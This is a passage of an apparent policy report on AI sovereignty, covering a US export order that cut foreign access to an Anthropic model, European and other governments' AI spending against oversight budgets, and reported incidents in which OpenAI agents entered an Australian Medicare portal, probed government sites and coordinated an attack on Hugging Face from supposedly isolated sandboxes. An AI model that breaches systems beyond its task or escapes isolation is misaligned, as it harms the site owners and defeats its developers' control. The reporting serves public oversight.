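European politicians reacted quickly. Bracy, in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, quotes Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister and 2027 presidential candidate, who called a country that depends on others for its technology "a nation that can be unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said that British researchers had been studying the model, British companies testing it and British hospitals piloting it. Fable had been public for only three days, so the hospital pilots must have been at an early stage.

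The damage was small because Europeans lost only two new models for 18 days and could still use Anthropic's older models and everything that OpenAI and Google sold. A similar order against a model that hospitals or tax offices had relied on for years would have been far more serious. The case shows that the US government was willing to cut off an American company's foreign customers without warning them. It is little evidence of how well Europe would cope with losing a model it couldn't replace.

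The order also made no exception for allies. It applied equally to a bank in London and a bank in Moscow, although Anthropic's own restrictions already limited who could buy its models. Britain had one of the closest relationships with American developers of any government, including early access for its testers, yet British users lost Fable at the same time as everyone else. This complicates the advice that middle powers should align with Washington in exchange for access.

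Governments had not always objected to Anthropic withholding a model. In April the company decided not to release an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to the public because it was so good at finding vulnerabilities. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, and Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, praised the company for limiting access. The difference in June was that a foreign government made the decision, suddenly and by nationality. This suggests that some officials would accept restrictions if they knew the rules in advance and the rules didn't shut out their own country.

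But even the April restrictions led to demands for a domestic substitute. European banks without access to Mythos were vulnerable to anyone who had it, and the French developer Mistral responded by starting work on its own model. Such safety measures can therefore push excluded countries to build their own models, whoever imposes them.

### Brussels, the G7 and the Global South

The order came while Brussels was arguing over the Europe 2031 scenario. Kaltheuner and Saari (2026) observed in *Europe’s AI Sovereignty Problem Runs Far Deeper Than Frontier Access* that Europeans almost unanimously saw it as a wake-up call. Kaltheuner and Saari thought the usual remedies could make dependence worse. Their example is Lovable, a Swedish company valued at $6.6 billion that lets people build websites by chatting with an AI. It sends its customers' requests to models from Anthropic and Google, and a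 week before the order it had announced that it would greatly expand its use of Google's cloud. Having two suppliers protected Lovable against an order aimed at only one of them, but would not help against an order covering all American models.

At a conference on large-scale AI risks in Leuven on 24 June, while Fable was still unavailable, some researchers linked the two worries that most politicians had kept apart. Schaefer (2026) reports in *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive* that Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute opposed copying America's "huge, autonomous models" in Europe "because of the safety consequences". Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe said investing public money in partnership with American companies would give a false sense of security. He preferred to build on Europe's strengths in lithography, chip packaging and specialised models.

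The leaders of the G7, the group of seven large democratic economies, met in the French Alps the week after the order. Users in all six other member countries had just lost access. The wars in Iran and Ukraine dominated the agenda, and the analyst Mark Scott wrote beforehand that tensions over AI were "simmering just under the surface". The G7 would be a natural place to agree on when a government may withhold a model from its allies, but any such rule would need the consent of the United States, which had just acted alone.

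Countries in the Global South came under the same rule as Europe but started from a different position. In April, India's finance minister had already called banks and officials together over the threat of attacks by people using Mythos, so the first concern there was defence. The June order illustrated the Pakistani delegate's complaint in Geneva about who writes the safety standards, though that complaint is much older than the order. The order also cannot be credited with July's treaty on the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier.

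### From demands to decisions

People who drew lessons from the cut-off mainly demanded domestic models, guaranteed access, and shared rules on when a model may be withheld. The dates of the main decisions around that time show which ones could have been responses to the cut-off.

| Decision | Date | Relation to the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral begins a model for banks without Mythos | After April 2026 announcement | Response to Anthropic's own restrictions |
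| European Commission's sovereignty package | 3 June | Nine days earlier |
| Canada's national AI strategy | Week of the order | Already written |
| Commerce's letters easing and lifting the controls | 26 and 30 June | Direct |
| Commission's plan for cybersecurity and AI | 7 July | Probable, for its passage on withdrawn access |
| Treaty on the World AI Cooperation Organization | 16 July | China proposed it in 2025 |

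At least three government decisions by December 2026 therefore have a clear or probable link to the cut-off, and two of them are American. A later national budget would count only if there were evidence that the order had changed it, because several sovereignty programmes were already growing.

Bracy mentions the Commission's package and Canada's strategy alongside the demand for domestic technology. Both programmes predate the order or came out in the same week, so the order can't have caused them. Canada's text promised new alliances among like-minded countries so that Canadians "have choices in the AI tools they use". The order did give politicians a vivid reason to defend such plans, which may affect how much treasuries spend on them.

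The demand for guaranteed access probably shaped the passage on withdrawn access in the Commission's July plan. Ballesteros proposes going further with procurement contracts that promise continued access, provide the means to switch suppliers and fallback access to essential assets, and impose real penalties if a supplier withdraws the service. These terms would help most in a commercial dispute because, as Ballesteros accepts, a big customer has less leverage over a government acting on security grounds. Spencer Fane advises American businesses to settle in their contracts who pays if the government forces a model offline, which assumes that this will happen again.

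Shared rules made some progress, but only within the United States. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with four measures: how much ability an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack the technique allows, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could learn it. By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would score low on at least the first. A scale would let governments say in advance how severe a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model, which the June letter did not do. But the companies drafting it sell the models, and it would first be used between them and the US government. Anthropic hopes it might become the start of a template for global coordination, but no foreign government would have a say in the arrangement as the company describes it.

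American companies have their own reason to want fixed rules. In July 2025 Trump created a programme to sell complete packages of American AI to allies, and Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) describes how the order conflicted with that programme. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) summarised the message to customers abroad as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI." A government that wants those customers has an incentive to cut off access rarely, though this did not prevent the June cut-off.

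The June 2026 cut-off disproved the claim that an ally would never cut off access, but one case can't show how often Washington will do it again. It is also a poor guide to what sovereignty language achieves, because the politicians most likely to comment and be quoted were those who already wanted domestic AI.

If British testers found a dangerous flaw in a British frontier model, the government would face the same choice that Washington faced, and people in Britain might lose access just as suddenly. But British ministers would make the decision, and British courts could review it. Europe has part of this authority without a frontier model of its own, through the Commission's powers under the AI Act. Unlike Lutnick's letter, those powers come from a published law, but the Commission can't use them to keep a model available if the United States wants to switch it off.

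## Unauthorised AI agents in other countries' systems

On 18 June 2026, while the American order still kept Australians from using Anthropic's newest models, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government website. Australia had no authority over OpenAI, and OpenAI had not kept the agent within its limits. National and human control had both failed, so the case is a good test of which failure governments try to repair. That summer, OpenAI's agents also broke into systems in the United States, OpenAI's home country.

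### The Medicare breach

OpenAI was testing the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament on 23 November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a statistics agency. It then got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, where it read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, which is plausible because the portal publishes only aggregate figures.

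Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said at first that the agent's dealings with three other government websites, including the Institute's, appeared "entirely normal", as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported. That is hard to reconcile with the released documents, which record a failed attempt to get the Institute's non-public data. By October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

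| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent gets into the Medicare portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing old test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, the agency behind Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness, rates the impact "low" and takes the portal offline |
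| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has announced it in New York |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing |
| 10 November | The government accepts all 18 recommendations of a review |

The email came 84 days after the breach. OpenAI was unaware of what its agent had done for up to 55 of those days, then took about 29 more to tell anyone. It said it spent the second period "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. New Australian laws already require firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours, according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). A similar rule, counted from 12 August, would have cut Australia's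 wait by 26 days, to 58. Most of the delay came from slow detection, which a notification duty doesn't fix.

OpenAI has since begun monitoring models in real time during training. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this allowed the company to tell the state government of New South Wales about a further hack within 48 hours. The Australian side had no such monitoring. At the hearing, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the Medicare breach might never have been discovered without the company's email.

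The prime minister's office did not hear for another nine days. OpenAI had reported a "security vulnerability". The term accurately described a weakness in an Australian website but left out the behaviour of an American agent, so the report went to people who repair websites. Services Australia's staff checked the weakness, looked for further damage and told the minister that the incident was "low impact" and had no regulatory implications. On 19 September somebody in the minister's office asked whether the agency had contacted the AI Safety Institute. It had not, and the staffer suggested doing so "as we will get asked when they were advised".

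### What people called it

Albanese and Marles made most of the early statements. OpenAI published an apology on 29 September, as Smalley and Greig (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*. After the government accepted the review's recommendations, Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) described the measures ministers wanted.

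| Who | Description | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthony Albanese, prime minister | An agent that "didn't accept 'no' for an answer" | A regulator, compulsory notification, independent checks of models |
| Richard Marles, deputy prime minister | An agent that chose to "scale the fence"; "relatively minor" in impact | Outside assessment of models |
| Tony Burke, home affairs minister | Nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded" | Updated criminal law |
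| Jo Briskey, chair of the parliamentary committee on AI | "Utterly unacceptable" | An explanation from the company |
| Toby Walsh, AI researcher | "We would prosecute humans who did such hacking" | Criminal liability for those in charge of AI companies |
| OpenAI | "A new kind of cyber incident"; actions "we did not intend" | Compulsory reporting with clear expectations |

Reporters mostly described the incident as a hack or breach by a "rogue" agent. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) said it might be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, and appeared beside a list of earlier Australian breaches. In 2022 hackers took the personal and health claims data of about 9.7 million customers of the insurer Medibank. As far as anyone knows, the OpenAI agent took no personal data, so the alarm was about an AI agent doing the hacking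 rather than the damage it caused.

None of the descriptions in the table mentions sovereignty. When a reporter asked whether another state was behind the breach, Albanese replied, "There is no suggestion of foreign actors here", according to The Indian Express' *An OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website. Why does it matter?*. OpenAI is foreign, so he evidently meant foreign governments. He had little reason under international law to call the hack a breach of sovereignty, because a state is generally responsible for a private company's actions only if it directs or controls them. Governments also disagree about whether hacking by a state breaks a rule of sovereignty. Britain's attorney general argued in 2018 that no such specific rule existed.

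Albanese did use milder national language. In November he said that Australians should "shape AI, rather than AI shape us", and that this meant shaping it "in Australia's interest" (The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards*, 2026). The "us" could be Australians or human beings. At the United Nations on 24 September he had leaned towards human beings, saying that AI should deliver for people, "not the other way around". He moved between worries about national control and human control as easily as the policy texts do, but this did no harm here because his remedies targeted the companies' behaviour.

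### Rules for the labs

The government plans a law that would give frontier companies six duties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's account, lists them:

1. Keep security controls at every stage of development and deployment.
2. Identify and manage serious risks from their models.
3. Allow independent evaluation of the models.
4. Notify the government of incidents rapidly.
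5. Publish safety and security frameworks.
6. Respond to new standards as the technology changes.

The AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations, and a new regulator could impose "significant penalties". The reference to every stage of development matters because the model that got into the Medicare portal was unreleased, so a law that covered only products on sale would not have applied to it.

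Some of the review's recommendations go further. One, quoted in *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) from Bot Mutiny, a site that tracks such incidents, is that the government consider compulsory, time-limited reports of "misaligned behaviour". Another is that it explore ways to support reports of near misses, which existing rules tend to leave out, according to the study of twenty middle powers.

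The most original proposal is a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Hacking laws usually require proof that a person intended to gain access, and in these cases there may be no such person. Australia adopted a similar corporate offence for foreign bribery in 2024. Applied to AI, the offence would let a court punish a company for failing to control its system without having to find that the company intended what the system did.

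OpenAI will probably escape punishment. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reported in September that the inquiry would examine criminal charges. But HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reported that the federal police later told parliament they had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The victim was a government agency, so the government could have made the report itself. In November, Albanese did not directly answer when journalists asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had broken no law.

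Australia learned of the breach through an email from the company responsible, and a company that expects prosecution has less reason to report one. The review therefore suggests protections like the existing "limited use" rules, which restrict what the government may do with information that firms volunteer about cyberattacks. Piper Alderman notes that the announcement of the six duties doesn't mention such protections. If the law creates the offence without them, Australia could learn less about such breaches than it does now.

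Independent evaluation also needs qualified people, and the Australian Computer Society asked of the government's plan, "Where are those people?" The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) reports that Rebecca Johnson, an evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, wants testers to examine how agents go about a task as well as whether they complete it. The Medicare agent shows why, because its task of looking up health statistics was harmless and only its method was wrong.

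### How far Australian law could reach

The duties would apply to frontier companies that want to operate in Australia, so the Australian government would be using access to its market to set rules for tests on computers in the United States. It has some further leverage because OpenAI and Anthropic were both partners in large data centres awaiting government clearance when the Medicare news broke. But the law would not cover a developer that sells nothing in Australia, although its agents could reach Australian websites just as easily.

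The US government may object as well. It has already called Australian plans to make technology companies responsible for users' safety "censorship". Henry Fraser, a technology law researcher, told TimesLIVE that the Australian government either didn't expect an American backlash over AI or had decided that public concern favoured acting anyway. Even before Albanese revealed the breach, 44 per cent of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity, according to an August survey cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

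### When the lab's own country was the victim

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a private American company, between 11 and 13 July. METR (2026), which tests AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it was known whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face noticed the attack within days, whereas the Australian agency missed a smaller one for three months.

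According to the Associated Press, OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had also probed US government sites during the summer. Within hours, the company paused training of its latest models. The Press Trust of India instead linked the pause to an incident on 20 September in which an agent in training contacted an outside chatbot, so the probing may not have been the main reason for the pause.

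In June the US government had stopped another company's models within hours of deciding they were dangerous. After the July attack, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI, according to Axios, and bills to halt the largest training runs went to committee. But OpenAI itself decided on the pauses in August and September, and President Trump still opposed a slowdown.

The United States had the strongest national control, but its government used that control least against the agents. This may be because the June order dealt with foreigners getting hold of an American model, a familiar kind of threat for which Commerce already had a procedure. Commerce had no such procedure for an American agent inside an American company's computers, and no foreign government had the authority to demand one.

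### Control over the lab or independence from it

In Europe, the June cut-off led people to demand domestic models and guaranteed access. The Medicare breach led Australians to demand notification, inspection and penalties, although Australia depends on the same companies. The most likely explanation is that the harms were different. A national model might replace a service that a foreign government has withdrawn, but it can't keep out an agent that somebody else runs. None of the six duties would pause the development of American AI or make Australia less dependent on it.

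The government still wants American investment. Marles called closer engagement with frontier companies one of the review's central recommendations and said that AI was not a technology Australia could "run away from". He had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in California in early September to discuss working together, about a week before the email arrived. OpenAI's security staff had known about the breach for at least three weeks by then. The desire for investment may weaken enforcement, because a regulator has a reason to be lenient with a company if the government hopes it will build a data centre.

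Australia was also a likely regulator of AI before any agent accessed its websites. It had banned social media accounts for under-16s, refused to relax copyright law for AI companies, created an Office of AI in July and planned AI laws for 2027. The breach can't explain the plan to regulate, though it probably explains the attention to misaligned agents and near misses.

Other measures work against any intruder, whoever owns it. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, asked for the portal's data to move to a better-protected government platform. Burke wants agencies to use AI to find weaknesses first because, by his account, the time between discovering a weakness and exploiting it has fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. Kwon, whose company's agents had just got into some Australian websites, gave Australian organisations similar and sound advice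 about protecting theirs.

On 21 September Australia joined more than 20 other countries in the Finnish and Norwegian call for human control of AI. The breach is unlikely to have caused the signature, because the prime minister's office had known of it for only two days and diplomats usually negotiate such texts for longer. But the Straits Times reports that the government used the breach to strengthen its case for joining, and Albanese cited it at the UnitedNations to argue for international standards. This is modest evidence that a failure of control can draw a government towards a coalition, and in this case there was very little talk of sovereignty.

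One government is a small sample. OpenAI told the Australian committee that it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents. Few of these incidents have become public. Governments that reacted by building their own systems, or did nothing, would also be harder to notice than one that held hearings.

### The inquiries in December 2026

By December the government still had not published the review itself. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. National AI standards specifying how companies must report incidents were due by the end of the year, with legislation to follow in 2027. Ministers had not settled the reporting deadline, the definition of a frontier company or the form of any new offence.

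Until a law passes, Australia depends on the companies' own searches. OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of records, using some 7,000 dedicated processors and spending more than $500,000 a day. Anthropic told the committee that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breach of an Australian government website. Both companies may well be right about what they found, but no Australian official has the power to check yet.

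## Spending and institutions built in sovereignty's name

Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reports that the European Commission's AI Office has a €9.08 million contract for outside experts to help it assess the risks of general-purpose models. OpenAI's search of its own records costs about as much every three weeks. The Commission has announced far larger sums for computing infrastructure that it calls sovereign. The contract and infrastructure figures mostly describe different kinds of money, which limits what comparing them shows about priorities.

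### What the EU has promised

In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen announced InvestAI, with a target of €200 billion. A group of more than 110 companies and other organisations pledged €150 billion of this, and the other €50 billion is a planned investment facility. EDRi's *The EU spends billions on AI, but can anyone track the money?* (2026), a guest article by the think tank Open Future, reports that the group doesn't disclose what each investor will contribute and that the facility had not yet raised any private capital. The Commission's first contribution came from existing programmes, such as Digital Europe and Horizon Europe, according to EUbusiness' *EU launches EUR 200m AI investment plan at Paris Action Summit*.

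The most concrete part of InvestAI is the plan for gigafactories. On 30 July 2026 the EU invited bids to build up to seven, at a total cost of about €30 billion. It expects at least €20 billion from private investors and offers up to €10 billion of public money. Agence Europe reports that each of up to four smaller sites could receive €100 million from the EU in a first phase and €400 million in a second. For up to three larger sites, ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* gives €200 million and €800 million. The EU's share is therefore, in millions of euros:

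- first phase: 4 × 100 + 3 × 200 = 1,000
- second phase: 4 × 400 + 3 × 800 = 4,000

Member states would match the EU's contribution, bringing the public total to €10 billion. Only the first €1 billion of EU money is firm, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). The rest depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which governments haven't agreed yet. The firm EU money for gigafactories is therefore 0.5% of the InvestAI headline figure.

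Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026) reported that nobody had submitted a bid by 22 October. This is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because the original deadline was still three weeks away and 77 groups had come forward in an informal round in 2025. EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, later moved the deadline for the smaller sites to 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish their budget procedures and commit their share (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)). The deadline for the larger sites is now 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. Some finance ministries had evidently not secured the money in time, even though their governments had talked about sovereignty for years.

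### The ratio to oversight

Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports, citing a parliamentary answer, that the AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit. The table compares sovereign spending first with the safety contract alone, then with the contract plus three years of salaries, at an assumed €150,000 per employee per year.

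| Sovereign AI money | Oversight money | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| InvestAI target, €200 billion | Safety contract, €9.08 million | 22,000 to 1 |
| Gigafactory total, €30 billion | Safety contract | 3,300 to 1 |
| Public share of gigafactories, €10 billion | Safety contract | 1,100 to 1 |
| Firm EU money, €1 billion | Safety contract | 110 to 1 |
| Firm EU money | Contract and 40 safety staff, €27 million | 37 to 1 |
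| Firm EU money | Contract and all 140 staff, €72 million | 14 to 1 |

A campaigner could quote the first row and a Commission spokesman the last, and both calculations would be correct. The fifth row is probably the fairest, because private pledges don't belong in a comparison of public priorities, and counting all of the AI Office's staff overstates its oversight work, since some of its units promote AI.

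A ratio of 37 to 1 doesn't prove neglect, because a data centre costs more than the people who test what runs in it. But the sums for oversight are also small in absolute terms. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a forum post urging safety researchers to apply, puts the part of the contract about loss of control at €1.8 million, which would pay four specialists €150,000 a year for three years. One per cent of the gigafactories' public money would pay for the whole safety contract eleven times over.

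The AI Office is constrained by hiring as well as money. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff and planned to hire another 35 by the end of the year. That would have brought it to about 160, but the 2026 parliamentary answer put the number at "more than 140".

Relabelled funds distort both sides of the comparison between spending on AI infrastructure and spending on oversight. In 2024 the Commission planned to pay for the AI Office by reshuffling the Digital Europe budget, which raised questions from member states (Kroet, *Commission's staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals*, 2024). In October 2025 it amended the same programme to contribute to the gigafactories as well (European Commission, *Digital Europe Programme amended to accelerate the Commission's digital ambitions*, 2025). The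 gigafactories and the AI Office therefore draw partly on the same budget. It's hard to tell how much either gained because the EU has no consistent method for tagging AI spending (Warso and Keser, *From frameworks to factories*). The European Court of Auditors recommended one in 2024, but the Commission rejected the recommendation.

### Britain, France, India and beyond

Britain's Sovereign AI Unit has £500 million, five times the initial £100 million that the government gave in 2023 to the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. The ratio would be lower over the same years, because the government has kept funding the institute. This comparison excludes the £14 billion of inward investment that, according to Chatham House, companies committed in response to the government's AI plan. Including it would raise the ratio of starting sums to about 145 to one, but inward investment is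 foreign by definition, so this would count American data centres as spending on British sovereignty.

France did something similar on a larger scale. At the Paris summit in February 2025, President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI, up to €50 billion of it from the United Arab Emirates. He has also said there is no such thing as "happy vassalage", presumably referring to dependence on the United States rather than the Emirates. Days before the summit, his government set up INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI. INESIA coordinates existing state bodies and isn't a separate legal entity. Those bodies bear its costs, so a ratio for France would be meaningless.

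India's national AI programme, which has about $1.25 billion, shows the starkest contrast within a single budget. When the cabinet approved it in March 2024, it allotted 4,563 crore rupees (a crore is ten million) to computing and 20.5 crore to "safe and trusted AI", a ratio of more than 220 to one. The safety money went mostly to work on matters like bias and privacy, which left even less for loss of control. India announced a national safety institute in January 2025, so later budgets may give safety a larger share.

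African governments' AI strategies often say more about the outside investment they hope to attract than about their own spending. Kenya's strategy names Microsoft, Google, Meta and Nvidia as investors, and acknowledges that relying on outside funding may limit the autonomy of local projects. Nigeria's lists Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon among the stakeholders who helped develop it. ICTworks, a site about technology in international development, cites these examples to argue that sovereign AI is a trap. It adds that South Africa had to withdraw a draft policy because AI tools used in writing it had invented citations.

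The Gulf states have the opposite problem, since they have capital but need permission. Under their bargain with Washington, the Emirates must also accept export controls and limits on working with China. They can therefore buy data centres in Europe while depending on Washington for their own.

### Racing or wider use

A data centre can serve a race to the frontier or let more people use existing models, and the EU's call for AI gigafactories allows both. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) describes the sites as a way to train frontier models without depending on the United States. *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (EuroHPC JU, 2026) also lists fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model, and inference, which means running one. The sites' intended users are mainly researchers, public bodies and small companies,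 few of whom will train a frontier model.

Several facts suggest the seven sites would be used more widely. Together they would have about 600,000 processors, a fifth of what Leicht's $500 billion allied model would need, spread across up to seven places. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta will invest over $700 billion in 2026, according to Il Riformista's *Il massimo di sovranità che l’Europa può permettersi sull’IA*. The column adds that the EU's original plan invoked CERN, the shared physics laboratory near Geneva, but the call spreads the money around because every government wants something at home. Few European firms could use a frontier-scale site. By June 2025, 33 models had reached the scale of GPT-4's training, and only two were European, both from Mistral (Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI Policy Brief*).

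Evidence from Europe's existing network of smaller "AI factories" supports the same conclusion. interface's *The European Union's AI Factories* examined thirteen of them and found that they suit research on medium-sized models but aren't enough to boost commercial AI across the EU.

So European politicians talk about a race but are buying something closer to a public utility. Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, has said that Europe lost the first part of the technological race but needn't lose the second. If he means the race to build frontier AI, the gigafactories won't prevent a second loss, because the first of these facilities should start operating only in 2028 or 2029.

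The hardware could still be used for other things later. An Nvidia H100 chip does roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a site with 100,000 of them, working at 40 per cent efficiency, would do 4 × 10¹⁹ a second. In about seven hours it would reach 10²⁴ operations, the point at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban a training run. A gigafactory running chatbots for hospitals would be harmless in itself, but a safety coalition would still have to inspect it to check that it was doing nothing else.

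Governments could make inspection easy or difficult. If the EU wrote access for inspectors into its gigafactory contracts now, while it is the main customer, it would have a model clause for an international agreement. The Commission promises that AI developed in the gigafactories will follow EU standards on safety and security (Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*), but that rule covers the models, and someone still has to be able to see what the machines are doing.

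### What the vendors sell

Nearly every purchase described here needs American chips. In February 2024 Jensen Huang told a government summit in Dubai that "every country needs sovereign AI", and he has since repeated it in Thailand, Japan, Denmark, France and elsewhere. He also told the Emirates' AI minister that putting a nation's language and culture into its own model was "not that costly". That is fair if the nation adapts somebody else's open model, but it is poor advice for a government that wants to keep up with the frontier. ICTworks reports that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million and that a training run for GPT-5 reportedly cost $500 million.

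The campaign has worked well for Nvidia, which sells to rival governments, but that doesn't show that Huang persuaded them to buy. European officials wanted the chips anyway. The EU's call came with letters of intent from Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, which the Commission presented as part of a trade deal with Washington.

Cloud companies sell "sovereignty as a service", as *'Sovereignty' Myth-Making in the AI Race* (Yew, Creasey and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) calls it. Amazon offers a European Sovereign Cloud, and Microsoft and Google offer controls that keep data in the country and encrypt it. A hospital that must store its records in Germany can use these products to do so, and encryption helps if only the hospital has the keys. But the customer pays a subscription for software that the vendor can change or turn off remotely.

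Yew and colleagues compare this to the contracts under which European companies built and ran railways and ports in the nineteenth century, in colonies and in places like the Ottoman Empire. The comparison may be too favorable to the cloud companies, because the railway contracts provided for eventual transfer of the line, while a cloud subscription does not transfer the infrastructure to the customer.

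A foreign vendor's remote off switch weakens a country's control over its AI, but it sometimes helps people keep AI under human control. If a model on a "sovereign" cloud began to attack other systems and the local operator couldn't stop it, it would help if the vendor in Seattle could. Governments that remove the foreign switch, as many reasonably want to, should have a working one of their own. Sellers of sovereign AI rarely mention this because their customers worry about being cut off, and few have asked how they would shut down a model themselves.

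### Institutions that cooperate

The safety institutes are the best evidence against the gloomy reading of these developments. Governments fund these national bodies and justify them partly by national security, yet in November 2024 nine countries and the EU formed an international network of them. Kenya was a founding member, alongside much richer countries such as Japan, Britain and the United States. Members have since tested models together, including in Swahili, and tried out common methods for testing agents. According to the OECD, the EU's AI Office represents the European Commission in the network.

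The network can run joint tests but can't impose joint limits, since it has no power to order a company to do anything. Its members' priorities have also changed, and in 2025 Britain and the United States both removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names. Still, the network shows that a government can build its own capacity to inspect AI and share it. The joint tests were also cheap, since they required no new data centres.

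The EU wants its data centres to be European, but it relies partly on American organisations for AI oversight. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* announces that FAR.AI, a Californian research organisation, will lead the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks under the AI Office's contract. Its partners include SecureBio (2026), another American organisation, which had already won a contract to build biological tests for the US government. This is good news for anyone worried about dangerous models, because Washington and Brussels will be using tests by some of the same people. However, strict believers in sovereignty might object, and both governments could miss the same dangers.

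Sovereignty arguments can also lead directly to safety work. *AI preparedness*, a set of policy options for Europe from the Centre for Future Generations, has a pillar called "defend digital sovereignty" that includes AI-powered defence of critical infrastructure and research on making open models safer to release, as well as a high-security sovereign data centre. Spending on safety needn't compete with spending on the data centre, but in a tight budget the data centre will probably be more popular because it is a visible achievement for ministers.

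Some governments have paid for models that anybody can use. Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology released Apertus in 2025 with its weights, code and training methods, and the EU supports OpenEuroLLM, a €37.4 million project in which about twenty European organisations are building open models. These models are well behind the frontier. A shared model can reduce duplication by replacing several national ones, but no large country has yet agreed to give up its own project for a common one.

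### Advice to governments

The main think tanks advising middle powers agree that self-sufficiency is out of reach. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper by Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026), advises governments to secure access to frontier models and use AI widely, without trying to own every layer of the technology. It suggests deciding for each layer whether to control it, steer it or depend on others. A government might keep health data under its own control, steer the market for applications through procurement, and depend on foreign chips. The paper also distinguishes dependence that lets a country learn something from its supplier, as Brazil does by running joint AI laboratories with China, from buying a finished system that the country can't audit and learns nothing from.

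The paper is sensible about dependence but has little on human control. None of its seven main recommendations is specifically about testing for dangerous abilities, though it does call for states to be able to evaluate AI. It lists "sleeper agents", models with hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions, as a danger of relying on foreign models, but a domestic model built on someone else's open weights could inherit the same problem.

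The institute's largest donor is Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, whose foundation has given it more than $100 million. Oracle sells cloud services to governments, including sovereign ones, so it gains when governments use AI widely on rented infrastructure. That is a reason to check the institute's advice, but the central point holds up because Chatham House reaches it too. Its paper argues that even the United States and China can't be fully self-sufficient, and it looks for where middle powers can gain partial control and leverage. The paper drew on interviews with people who build sovereign AI, who have an interest in believing that some of it is worth building.

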